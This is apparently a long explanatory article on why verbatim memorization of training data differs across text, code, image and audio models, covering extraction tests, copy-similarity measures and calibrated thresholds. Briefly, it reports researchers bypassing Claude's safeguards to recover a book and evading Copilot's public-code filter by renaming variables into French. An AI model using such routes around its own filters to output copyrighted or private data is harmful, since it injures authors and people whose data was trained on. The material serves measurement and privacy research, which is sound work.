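# Why verbatim memorization differs across text, audio, image and code models

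## Memorization, extraction and how the four kinds of model generate

Generative models learn from large collections of text, code, images or sound to produce material of the same kind, and they sometimes reproduce their training data. A language model can output a page of a published novel word for word, and an image generator can output a photograph from its training set with barely visible differences. This matters to authors and artists, whose copyright it may infringe, and to anyone whose phone number or picture is in a training set.

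How often models memorize their training data verbatim seems to depend heavily on the medium. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model, the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and got back nearly the entire book. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered 95.8% of the same book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model, after bypassing its safeguards. These are extreme cases. Most of the models in the first study had memorized little or nothing of most of the 200 books, and most experiments in the second recovered 10% of a book or less.

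Developers' own audits of music models have found nothing comparable. *MusicLM* (2023), the paper on Google's text-to-music system of that name, reports exact matches for under 0.2% of training examples, even when the model started from ten seconds of the original. *Long-form music generation with latent diffusion* (2024), the paper on Stable Audio 2, reports 5,566 repeated recordings in the training set, which is the material a model is most likely to copy. The developers listened to the generated pieces closest to the training data and heard no copies. The difference could come from music itself, from the way these models generate it, or from the tests.

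### Memorization, extraction and membership inference

A model memorizes a specific example during training when its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) come to encode it, so that the model gives that example unusually high probability. Extraction means getting a memorized example to appear in the model's output. This can happen later, when somebody uses the model, but a memorized example may never be extracted.

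That order of events has become a legal argument. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it showed outputs that followed its articles for hundreds of words. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated the prompts, and the economist Tyler Cowen joked that a toothpick also contains the day's lead article if measured in exactly the right way. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2025) argue in *The Files Are in the Computer* that the prompt only brings out what training already put in the weights. Their argument is stronger on the facts of that case, because the prompts ran from a sentence to several paragraphs and the copied text continued well beyond them.

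Reproducing a text is weak evidence of memorization when the prompt largely determines the output. Any capable model will repeat a sentence on request, whether or not the sentence was in its training data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, tried an earlier method that searches for an odd, short prompt that will trigger a chosen quotation. On Llama 2 13B, it worked both for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended. The model may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but this method cannot show it. Showing it requires running the same test on similar material from outside the training data. Only a probability of generating the text above that baseline counts as evidence of memorization.

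Membership inference has a narrower goal than extraction. It tests whether a given example was in the training data, and the tester normally already has the example. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, rank it as the least revealing attack on a model's training data. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) point out in *SoK* that a successful test implies the model retained something about the example, but the test doesn't show what that was.

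### How text and code models generate

A language model reads and writes tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A rule called the decoding policy then selects one. The program appends that token to the text and runs the model again. Models that generate this way, with each step conditioned on the previous ones, are called autoregressive. Code models work the same way, with brackets, indentation and variable names as tokens.

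Training raises the probability a model gives to each actual next token. Carlini and colleagues note that a model would solve this task perfectly by memorizing what follows every passage in the training set. Large models are far from doing so, since on average they predict training text and unseen text about equally well. But they still memorize particular examples, which these averages don't reveal. The same researchers extracted names, phone numbers and pieces of code from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

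Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt always gives the same output. Random sampling draws the next token in proportion to the model's probabilities, so outputs vary between attempts. Top-k sampling, a common compromise, draws only from the k most likely tokens.

The usual extraction test splits a training example into a prefix and a suffix, gives the model the prefix, and checks whether it produces the suffix. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) give the example of a training set that contains the line "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789" under greedy decoding, the number is extractable. In practice, the prefix and suffix are often 50 tokens each, or about 25 words of the text in that study.

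With random sampling the result is a probability, which is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(suffix | prefix) = P(token 1 | prefix) × P(token 2 | prefix, token 1) × … × P(token 50 | prefix, tokens 1 to 49)

Because the token probabilities multiply, a model that gives every correct token a probability of 90% will produce the complete 50-token suffix only about once in 200 attempts.

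### Memorized but not extractable

The same arithmetic shows how a model can memorize a passage that nobody can extract. For a 50-token suffix from a novel, the model might give the correct token a probability of 0.9 at 45 positions, but only 0.01 at the other five, where a more ordinary word is likelier. The probability of generating the complete suffix is then 0.9⁴⁵ × 0.01⁵, or about 9 × 10⁻¹³.

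Greedy decoding always goes wrong at the first of those five places. Random sampling would need about 3.4 trillion attempts for a 95% chance of producing the passage once, which would take more than a century at a thousand attempts a second. But suppose comparable passages from a book the model was not trained on never have a probability above 10⁻²¹. The novel's passage is then nearly a billion times likelier than the most likely of them, and general predictability does not explain a difference that large. The model has memorized the passage, even though neither decoding policy will extract it from that prefix.

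The numbers in this example are invented, except for the threshold of 10⁻²¹. Cooper and colleagues measured a threshold of that order of magnitude for *The Da Vinci Code* in Llama 3.1 70B, using a later book by the same author as the control. By that standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of the novel. Only 12.3% was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. The 68.5% figure is less precise than its decimal suggests because it depends on how well one control book stands in for the original, but the gap between the two figures is large.

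When one prompt fails to extract a string, a different prompt might succeed. Carlini and colleagues found strings that models reproduced only when given a longer prefix. A failed extraction therefore doesn't prove that the string wasn't memorized, and Hartmann and colleagues argue that any measure based on known extraction methods will underestimate what the weights hold.

### How diffusion models generate

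Most image generators work by diffusion, which turns noise into a finished picture over many small steps. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, describe such models as nothing more than image denoisers. In each round of training, the program takes a training image and mixes it with random noise:

noised image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise

The image is almost clean when a is close to 1 and pure noise when a is 0. The network receives the noised image and the step number and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error of that prediction over many images and noise levels.

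The program generates an image by starting from pure noise and repeatedly using the network to remove a little of it. Every step revises the whole picture, so the model doesn't finish one part before starting the next. A separate text encoder converts the caption into numbers, which steer each step.

The usual memorization attack on a diffusion model starts from a caption or label, since there is no prefix to continue. Diffusion models also have no close counterpart to greedy decoding, because fixing the starting noise makes the output repeatable but doesn't make it the most likely image. Researchers cannot multiply token probabilities to find how likely a training image is, because a diffusion model's likelihoods have no closed form. Nasr and colleagues worked around these limits by generating many images for the same caption from different starting noise. Those images should differ, so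 when several are nearly identical, the model has probably memorized a training image.

### What a codec does

A language-style model can also generate sound or images if a codec first turns them into tokens. The codec's encoder compresses a recording or an image into tokens, and its decoder turns the tokens back into sound or pixels, with some loss.

*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) describes how MusicGen, an open music model from Meta, represents and generates audio. Its codec divides each second of audio, which contains 32,000 samples, into 50 frames. Each frame becomes four tokens, each with 2,048 possible values. The first token gives a rough version of the frame, the second corrects the error left by the first, and the other two make finer corrections. A second of audio therefore takes 200 tokens, and a 30-second clip takes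 6,000. MusicGen predicts these tokens autoregressively, much as a text model predicts words, and the codec's decoder turns them into a waveform.

A test with a 50-token suffix is very different for text and audio. The suffix covers about 25 words of prose, but it would cover only a quarter of a second of MusicGen's audio if the test counted all four tokens in each frame.

Images can go through the same process. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) studies image generators that take their tokens from an encoder, which compresses a picture into a grid of features. In the standard version, the encoder then replaces each feature with the nearest entry in a learned table. These generators can complete a picture from its first tokens, so the prefix test applies to them as it does to text models.

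Because the codec is lossy, a music model that reproduced every token of a training song would still produce only an approximation of the original recording. MusicLM's output can differ further because a second stage adds acoustic detail, which can vary even when the first-stage tokens match exactly.

Diffusion models for music and images also often use a compressed version of the data, but a continuous one, made of lists of real numbers instead of entries from a table. Stable Audio 2 works this way.

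### Candidate explanations

Six things could account for the different rates of copying, alone or together.

- The measure of copying matters because a demand for identical output misses close copies: in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), one passage of *Orlando* has a 0.07% chance of coming out of Llama 2 70B exactly and a 41% chance of coming out with at most five token edits.
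- Tokenization decides how many separate choices a model must get right to reproduce a given stretch of a work.
- Repetition in the training data makes extraction more likely, as Carlini and colleagues found for text, and some media may contain more repeated material than others.
- Length and supplied context pull in opposite directions, since a longer suffix gives more chances of a slip while a longer prefix makes the right continuation easier to find.
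- Sampling can lead a model away from a memorized example that another decoding policy would have reproduced.
- The method of generation may itself affect memorization, because an autoregressive model extends a sequence it has already begun while a diffusion model refines the entire sample at once.

Raw comparisons between media cannot separate the effect of the medium from that of the generation method, because the two usually vary together. Text and code models are mostly autoregressive. For text-to-image generation, *Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) describes diffusion as the dominant approach, with autoregressive models developing alongside it. Comparing Llama with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, therefore changes the medium, the generation method, the training data and the memorization test all at once.

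Developers use both methods for music, but the evidence is too thin to show whether the method affects copying. MusicLM is autoregressive and Stable Audio 2 uses diffusion, and audits of both found little copying. However, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, count only six music systems with published memorization audits, and those audits used different detectors that pick up different kinds of copy. Differences in model size also complicate comparisons with text. The largest MusicGen model in *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (2023) has 3.3 billion parameters, or weights, against Llama's 70 billion. Within one family of text models, Carlini and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in size raised the extractable share of a test set rich in repeated text by 19 percentage points.

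Models that break the usual pairing of medium and generation method allow better comparisons. According to heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o*, OpenAI describes the image generator in GPT-4o as autoregressive, unlike its earlier DALL-E. Some newer language models use diffusion and fill in masked words at any position. Wang and Asokan (2026) show in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* that testing with prefixes alone underestimates how much training data can be extracted from these models. Experiments that keep the method fixed and change the medium are rarer. In one, reported in *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025), two diffusion models shared the same design and text prompts, and the image model memorized more than the 3D shape model.

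## What counts as a verbatim copy in each medium

How much a model appears to copy depends partly on what the tester counts as a copy. A verbatim copy is identical to a training example in the units the tester compares, such as tokens, characters or pixels. A near-verbatim copy differs from the training example by no more than a small distance that the tester specifies.

Requiring an exact match works as a test for text, because a model can easily reproduce a sentence letter for letter. It hardly works for photographs and recordings, where a copy indistinguishable from the original to a person may still differ in most of its pixels or samples. In *Exploring Musical Roots*, Barnett, Flores Garcia and Pardo (2024) liken applying the text standard to images to deciding that a sentence isn't memorized because the model produced it in italics.

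### Text

The strictest measure is exact token match, which requires the model to produce every token of the suffix. If the model changes one word of a 50-word passage, the output doesn't count as a match.

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. The passage with one changed word is a single edit from the original. Dividing by length makes long and short passages comparable. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, accept an output as similar to degree r when

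edit distance / length of the longer text ≤ 1 − r

so r = 0.9 allows edits to a tenth of the passage. Cooper and colleagues use a fixed allowance of five token edits for a 50-token suffix.

BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many sequences of one to four words two texts share. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) count a continuation as memorized if its BLEU score is above 0.75, a threshold they chose by reading examples. With this definition, they found up to twice as many memorized examples as with exact matching. They warn that it may overcount or undercount memorization.

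BLEU and edit distance can give different results for the same passage. Suppose a model changes five words out of 50. The edit distance is five wherever the changes fall. If the changed words are next to each other in the middle of the passage, the BLEU score is about 0.86. If they are scattered, each one breaks several runs of words, and the score falls to about 0.73, so the passage no longer counts as a copy under the 0.75 rule.

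How closely an output must match the original to count as a copy also depends on the harm. Changing one word of a novel still leaves a copy, but a phone number with one wrong digit no longer reaches its owner. But a rule that bans only exact copies is easy to get around. When Ippolito and colleagues blocked a language model from producing any run of words in their index of its training data, it produced near-copies with misspellings, different spacing or "&" for "and".

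### Code

Software engineers had a classification of near-copies, which they call clones, long before code models existed. Svajlenko and Roy (2020), in *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking*, give the four standard types:

- Type-1 clones are identical except for spacing, layout and comments.
- Type-2 clones can also differ in the names of variables and functions, and in literal values such as numbers.
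- Type-3 clones have statements that somebody added, removed or changed.
- Type-4 clones do the same or a similar job with dissimilar code, such as a recursive and an iterative version of the same sorting algorithm.

To find Type-1 clones, a program splits the code into tokens, discards comments and spacing, and looks for identical sequences. For Type-2 clones, it first replaces every name with one placeholder and every literal value with another. Type-3 clones require a similarity threshold, and researchers disagree on where to set it. They also disagree on how similarly two functions must behave to count as Type-4 clones.

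These types are useful when a model reproduces code but renames a variable. Exact matching fails at the variable's first appearance. Edit distance counts every appearance, so renaming a variable that occurs eight times counts as eight edits, even though only one name changed. Replacing variable names with placeholders in both versions before comparing them reduces the distance to zero.

Ippolito and colleagues tested GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, with its option to block suggestions that match public code turned on. When they prompted it with the start of a famous function from the video game *Quake*, Copilot stopped before completing the function. When they translated the prompt's variable names into French, Copilot completed the function with French names. The filter appeared to look for overlaps of about 150 characters, so it missed this Type-2 clone.

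Placeholders can also produce false matches, because two functions with the same structure and different names may do different things. Short matches are especially unreliable, so clone detectors typically ignore those below a minimum length of 6 to 15 lines or 30 to 100 tokens. Longer matches can also occur without copying. *A Survey on Software Clone Detection Research* (Roy and Cordy, 2007) describes "accidental cloning", in which programmers who never saw each other's work write similar code because they use the same programming interfaces.

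Type-4 clones require a test of behavior. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, have an AI agent run the original function and the model's version on about ten different inputs. The agent compares everything it can observe, including returned values, errors and files written:

functional similarity = inputs with identical results / inputs tested

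The researchers treat a behavior score of 0.8 or more as the same behavior. In one example, the model's function scored 0.8 on behavior but only 0.26 on BLEU, so a text comparison would have missed it. Because a good programmer could independently write a function with the same behavior, the researchers count the model's function as memorized only if a similar model that was not trained on that data fails the same test.

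### Images

Nasr and colleagues measure the distance between two images pixel by pixel:

distance(a, b) = √( Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are corresponding color values on a scale from 0 to 1, and d is the number of values. Identical images have a distance of 0. Stable Diffusion's copy of a portrait of the evangelist Anne Graham Lotz was 0.031 from the original. A generated picture of Barack Obama was instantly recognizable but more than 0.3 from every training image, so the researchers didn't count it as memorized. They note that a new picture of a real person can still harm that person's privacy.

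Plain pixel distance makes images with the same background look too similar. For example, suppose two product photographs have identical gray backgrounds and each is divided into 16 tiles. If 15 tiles match perfectly and the tile with the product has a distance of 0.4, the distance for the whole image is only 0.1. To avoid this, Nasr and colleagues compared generated images tile by tile and used the largest distance, which in this example is 0.4.

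A recolored photograph creates the opposite problem. Raising every color value by 0.2 gives a distance of 0.2, over six times that of the Lotz portrait, although anyone would recognize the picture. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) shows obvious copies that a pixel test missed because they were cropped differently or slightly distorted.

Researchers often use SSCD (Self-Supervised Copy Detection) to detect copied images. *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues, 2022) introduced this neural network, which is designed to turn an image into a list of numbers that stays similar when somebody edits the image. The score for a pair of images is the cosine similarity of their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Common thresholds for counting a pair as a copy are 0.7 and 0.75.

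SSCD handles the recolored photograph well. *MONET* (2026), a paper on an image dataset of the same name, reports that SSCD also finds flipped images, large crops and replaced backgrounds. The paper also shows false matches with scores above 0.9 between images that share a template. A high score is strong evidence of resemblance, but a person still needs to look at the images to decide whether one is a copy.

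#### Whole-image, local and template copies

An image model can reproduce an entire training picture, called a whole-image copy, or only part of one while the rest varies, called a local copy. In an example from *TACO* (Gu, Wang and Wang, 2026), Stable Diffusion kept the memorized content from one attempt to the next but changed the color of the wall.

A template copy is a local copy that comes from a set of nearly identical training images. Webster's example is a series of shop photographs in which only the carpet changes color. The model reproduces the rest of the room and varies the carpet.

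To detect template copies, Webster searches the training set for the images closest to the output, since the best match may belong to a different caption. Webster then masks the part that varies and measures pixel distance over the rest. The largest-tile method would fail here because the carpet would determine the result. However, Webster's method misses a copied patch that has moved to another part of the picture.

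Studies that use the same SSCD threshold can still label the same score differently. *Finding NeMo* (2024) starts with prompts already known to trigger memorization and generates ten images for each. It labels a prompt "verbatim memorized" if the best score is above 0.7 and "template memorized" otherwise. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) generates 20 images per prompt and classifies the prompt as normal if none scores above 0.7. A prompt with a best score of 0.6 would count as template memorized in the first study and as normal in the second.

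### Music and other audio

An audio model can copy a recording, a composition or both. The recording is one performance, with its voices, instruments and studio sound. The composition is the melody and other musical ideas that another performer could use. Barnett and colleagues list both, along with lyrics, as things copyright can protect. A model that reproduces two seconds of a drum track may copy the recording and almost nothing of the composition. If a model generates a well-known song in a new voice, it may copy the composition but very little of the original recording.

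Token match tests whether the model generated the same codec tokens as the training recording. It can detect a copied recording but not the same song sung by someone else, since a different singer would change the tokens throughout. Audio fingerprinting, which Shazam uses to recognize songs, has a similar limit because it relies on fine details of the sound that, according to Barnett and colleagues, generative models don't usually recreate.

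A looser method compares mel-spectrograms, which chart a sound's energy in each frequency band over time. Modrzejewski and colleagues cite evidence that this detects memorization more reliably than searching with embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network computes to represent a clip.

Embedding similarity works much like SSCD, but the result depends on what the network learned to represent. Barnett and colleagues split songs into three-second clips and compared them with 5 million clips from the training data of VampNet, an open music model. One of the two embeddings they used was CLAP, which is trained to match sounds with written descriptions. Two calm piano pieces could plausibly get similar CLAP embeddings without sharing a melody. *Stable Audio Open* (2024), a paper on an open audio generator, used CLAP to pick the 50 outputs closest to the training data, which were then checked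 by ear.

Cover-song identification is designed to recognize the same composition despite changes of singer, instruments, speed or key. *Bob's Confetti* (2025) reports that the developers of YuE, a song generator, measured memorization with the cover-song model ByteCover2, though only for the top 1% of matches.

When a model writes music as notes, a tester can compare compositions directly. *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* (2025) turns each melody into a string of symbols and finds the most similar melody in the training set. The paper lists a memorization ratio of 5% for songs written by people, so some resemblance between songs is normal.

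A token match would miss a new vocal version of a song, and a fingerprint test probably would too, but cover-song identification should find it. If the words are the same, comparing the lyrics as text would also find it. A low rate of token matches is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't copy melodies.

### When a match is evidence of memorization

A model may be able to complete a passage word for word even if the passage was not in its training data. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and collected 151,598 passages it could complete exactly, each with a 25-token prefix and a 25-token suffix. They then deleted every exact occurrence of these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch.

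The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages. The researchers searched the training data for a random sample of these and found near-duplicates of every one. A stricter filter, which removed any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, reduced the share to about 1%. The passages the model could still complete after that were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

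A second experiment used texts too recent for the models to have seen, with 2,000 corrupted versions of each. One method of corruption replaced about half the tokens with random ones. After a little training on these versions, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could reproduce the original word for word. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the work with another model, which completed 74.4% of the test sequences exactly without having seen them in their exact form.

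Cooper and colleagues disagree that extraction is therefore unreliable evidence of memorization. They argue that a passage with a near-duplicate in the training data isn't really unseen, so completing it is memorization. They also argue that a match must be compared with a baseline from unseen text, as the Gretzky and Brunson quotations showed.

Their first point is convincing for the deletion experiment, since Liu and colleagues found the near-duplicates themselves. It is less complete for the corrupted texts. Replacing half the tokens in a 50-token passage puts it roughly 25 edits from the original, far beyond an allowance of five. By that standard the original was not in the training data, yet the model still learned it from that data. A verbatim match can therefore show that a model learned a text from its training data without showing that the data contained a clean copy. This matters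 in a dispute about whether a developer used a particular file, but much less for whether the model can leak the file's contents.

### How the calibrated threshold works

Cooper and colleagues turn their second argument into a statistical test. They applied it to OLMo 2 32B, a language model with public training data, as follows:

1. They drew 5,000 passages at random from Wikipedia entries in the training data, dated from January 2021 to December 2023. As controls, they drew 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024, after the training data ended.
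2. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and calculated the probability that it would generate the next 10 or 50 tokens exactly.
3. They chose an acceptable false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. This is the chance of wrongly calling an unseen passage memorized.
4. They ranked the control passages by probability and took the Kth-highest probability as the threshold. With N controls and a false-positive rate of α, K is α × (N + 1), rounded down. Here that is 0.001 × 5,001, which gives K = 5.
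5. They counted a training passage as memorized only if its probability was above that of the fifth-highest control.

If a new passage is unseen and otherwise comparable to the controls, it is equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of being in the top five is 5/5,001, or just under 0.1%. This probability applies to each passage separately, so testing 5,000 unseen passages would produce about five false positives on average.

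At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the probability threshold was 0.95 for 10-token suffixes but only 0.0000089 for 50-token suffixes. The model is nearly certain of a few unseen 10-token suffixes because they are so predictable, but it rarely assigns an unseen 50-token suffix a probability of even one in 100,000.

With greedy decoding, OLMo 2 exactly reproduced 7.54% of the 10-token training suffixes. The test's false-positive rate on unseen text was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction was what predictability alone would produce. For 50-token suffixes, the model reproduced 0.74%, and the measured false-positive rate was 0.04%. That rate was too high because it came from a single control passage that turned out not to be unseen.

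#### Thresholds for individual books

A single book needs a different procedure because its passages are not independent samples. Besides *The Da Vinci Code*, Cooper and colleagues paired three other books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with later books by the same authors. For *The Hunger Games*, the control was *Sunrise on the Reaping*, published in 2025. They calculated the probability of every overlapping 50-token suffix in both books and used the control's highest probability as the threshold.

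Older quotations first had to be removed from the controls. *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was almost certainly in the model's training data, and these lines would have made the threshold far too high. Without them, the thresholds for the four books were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹.

By this test, the model had memorized 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. In Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*, only one suffix passed. Raising the thresholds by a factor of 100,000 lowered the figures for the first two books only to 46.4% and 28.4%, so the results don't depend entirely on borderline cases.

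These percentages have no guaranteed false-positive rate. If the later book is less predictable for reasons unrelated to training, the threshold will be too low and the test will find too much memorization. Undetected quotations have the opposite effect. Sometimes no good control exists. For example, there are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to use for comparison.

#### Baselines for other media

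The same idea matters for code. When Meeus and colleagues tested OLMo-3-32B on one set of Python functions, it completed 1.6% of them nearly verbatim. An earlier version of the model, not yet trained on that set, completed 1.2%. That version may have seen similar code elsewhere, so its completions could reflect predictable code, earlier memorization or both. Either way, the 1.6% alone would overstate how much the model memorized from training on this set.

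Step 4 of the Wikipedia test only requires scores that can be ranked, so in principle it could also use SSCD or cover-song similarity. A tester could compare a model's outputs with training images or songs and with unseen ones from the same source. The unseen images would need the same mix of stock layouts, logos and portraits as the training images, and the unseen songs would need the same mix of genres and common chord patterns as the training songs.

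### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

| Medium | Measure | What counts as a copy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Exact token match | Every token is the same | One changed word hides a copy |
| Text | Edit distance | No more than a set number or share of edits | Accepts a phone number with a wrong digit |
| Text | BLEU | Enough shared runs of words, often a score above 0.75 | Scattered changes lower the score more than adjacent ones |
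| Code | Type-1 or Type-2 match | Same code apart from layout, or also apart from names and values | Common structures match by accident |
| Code | Type-3 match | Similar code with some changed statements | No agreed threshold |
| Code | Type-4 match | Same behavior, for example on 80% of test inputs | Independent solutions can behave the same way |
| Images | Pixel distance, whole or by tile | Color values are close throughout | Recoloring or cropping hides a copy |
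| Images | Masked pixel distance | Color values are close outside a region that varies | Misses patches that have moved |
| Images | SSCD | Similarity above about 0.7 or 0.75 | Images from a shared template can match |
| Audio | Token match or fingerprint | Same recording | Misses a new performance of the song |
| Audio | Embedding similarity | Clips have similar embeddings | Can confuse similar style with copying |
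| Audio | Cover-song or melody match | Same composition | Doesn't show that the recording was copied |

These measures have no common scale. An SSCD score of 0.75 does not indicate the same degree of copying as a BLEU score of 0.75, and neither can be converted into a probability like those in the Wikipedia test.

The percentages also have different denominators. Text studies often report a share of training passages, while image studies may report a share of prompts. Some studies choose material that is especially likely to be memorized. Nasr and colleagues, for example, took captions from the 350,000 most duplicated images they could find. They also generated 500 images per caption, which gives a rare copy many more chances to appear than the single attempt per prefix in a greedy text test.

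Raw percentages can mislead even for one model and one medium. In the greedy Wikipedia test, OLMo 2 reproduced 10-token suffixes about ten times as often as 50-token suffixes. When Cooper and colleagues instead used the thresholds for a 0.1% false-positive rate and subtracted that rate from the results, the order reversed, with memorization found in 1.06% of the passages with 10-token suffixes and 2.64% of those with 50-token suffixes.

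## What has been extracted from text and code models

Text and code are the easiest two media to compare because the models usually share an architecture and tokenize their training data in much the same way, and many are trained on both. If a model reproduces one more readily than the other, the cause is probably in the training data or the test.

### Early extraction from GPT-2

Carlini and colleagues extracted both prose and code from GPT-2. OpenAI never released the training data, so the researchers looked for copied text in the model's output. They generated 600,000 samples, some of them prompted with snippets of web text, and picked out those to which GPT-2 assigned unusually high probability. One of their six measures compared that probability with how far an ordinary file compressor could shrink the sample. Simple repetition, such as the same phrase over and over, compresses well,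 so a sample with high probability that compresses poorly is more likely to be memorized.

"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" (2021) tested 1,800 GPT-2 outputs that seemed likely to be memorized, using web searches and a check of the training data by GPT-2's developers. It identified 604 memorized examples. This rate of one in three does not indicate how often GPT-2 copies in ordinary use, because the outputs were chosen from the most suspicious samples.

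The 604 examples extracted from GPT-2 included 109 pieces of news, 79 log files and error reports, 54 licenses and legal notices, 31 pieces of code and 30 configuration files. The researchers extended one snippet of code until they had the entire 1,450-line file. GPT-2 almost never reproduced the code's authorship notice or terms of use, which are often in a separate file, so a programmer who used its output would have had no sign of whose code it was.

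In a 2022 scaling study, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, several of the same researchers prompted models with known training text instead of searching their output. The memorization rate rose with model size, prompt length and repetition in the training data.

### How to score a whole book

A model can memorize nearly all of a book even if its average memorization rate across a large training set is low. Llama 3.1 70B reproduces only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta used to train its Llama models. But Cooper and colleagues found that the same model had memorized effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Defendants in copyright cases have used low average rates like this 0.6% to describe memorization as a rare bug.

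To find such cases, they tested 200 books one at a time on 14 models with published weights. They took 100 tokens from the start of a book, moved forward ten characters, took another 100 tokens, and continued to the end. *The Great Gatsby* produces about 27,000 overlapping passages this way. For each one, they calculated the probability that the model, given the first 50 tokens, would generate the next 50 exactly. They used top-k sampling with k set to 40, and counted a suffix as extractable if its probability was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts. The score for the book is its coverage:

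coverage = characters inside at least one extractable suffix / characters in the book

The passages overlap because outsiders rarely know how a developer divided a book for training, and a model may complete a sentence from one starting point but not from another a few words away.

Someone without the book could not necessarily extract it from a model with high coverage, because the tester supplies 50 tokens of the real text every time and, at the 0.1% threshold, might need a thousand attempts to get the next 50. Coverage is lower at stricter thresholds. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage is 96.3% at a threshold of 0.1%, 90.9% at 1% and 43.3% at 50%. The last figure means that over two-fifths of the book lies in fragments that the model would reproduce at least half the time.

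For this one book, the researchers also got the model to generate nearly the whole novel, starting from "Mr. and Mrs. D", with a program supplying the chapter headings. They used beam search, a decoding method that follows several possible continuations at once and keeps the likeliest. The model's context was limited to the latest 3,000 tokens, so for most of the book it was continuing its own output. The result scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Most differences were in formatting, such as spacing and capitals, though the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. The researchers describe this as an extreme case.

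#### Tests on books the models had not seen

In one of two checks on their 0.1% threshold, Cooper and colleagues ran the test on Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. In Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, they found four small extractable areas, which contained widely copied quotations, including one from the King James Bible and one from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama.

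Llama models were also tested on four books published in 2025, after their training had ended. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce the copyright notice and some popular quotations in one of them, *Great Big Beautiful Life*. No other suffix from that book had a probability above 10⁻¹⁵, a trillionth of the threshold. These controls make false positives unlikely for a book's original prose. They also show that a model can reproduce a few passages from a book without having trained on it.

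#### Counting near-copies

Coverage requires exact copies of each suffix, so it misses passages that differ by a comma. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* measures the effect on 10,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in the training data of OLMo 2 32B. With greedy decoding, the model reproduced 0.61% of the suffixes exactly and 1.62% with at most five token edits. Counting every suffix with at least a 0.1% probability raised the exact rate to 1.42% and the near-verbatim rate to at least 2.57%. The choice of measure alone therefore changed the rate more than fourfold for the same model and passages. Rates on newer Wikipedia passages, which the model had not seen, were close to zero.

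In *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages met the 0.1% probability threshold for Llama 2 70B only when near-copies were counted. For 1,289 of these, the model could not produce the exact text under top-k sampling. Often, only punctuation prevented an exact match. In one passage, the model was likely to get the space after a dash wrong, but the near-copies had a combined probability of 78%. The paper suggests that the training data may have contained several editions of the novel. If so, an exact-match test can miss a passage because the model learned it from more than one edition.

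### Why results vary so much between books

In Llama 3.1 70B, most of the 200 books had coverage below 2%, but Toni Morrison's *Beloved* had 12.5% and Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* 49.1%. Every model Cooper and colleagues tested reproduced almost nothing from David Henry Hwang's play *M. Butterfly* beyond the copyright notice. The researchers chose only half of the books at random. The other half included bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who had sued Meta, so the share of heavily memorized books in this sample is not an estimate for all of Books3.

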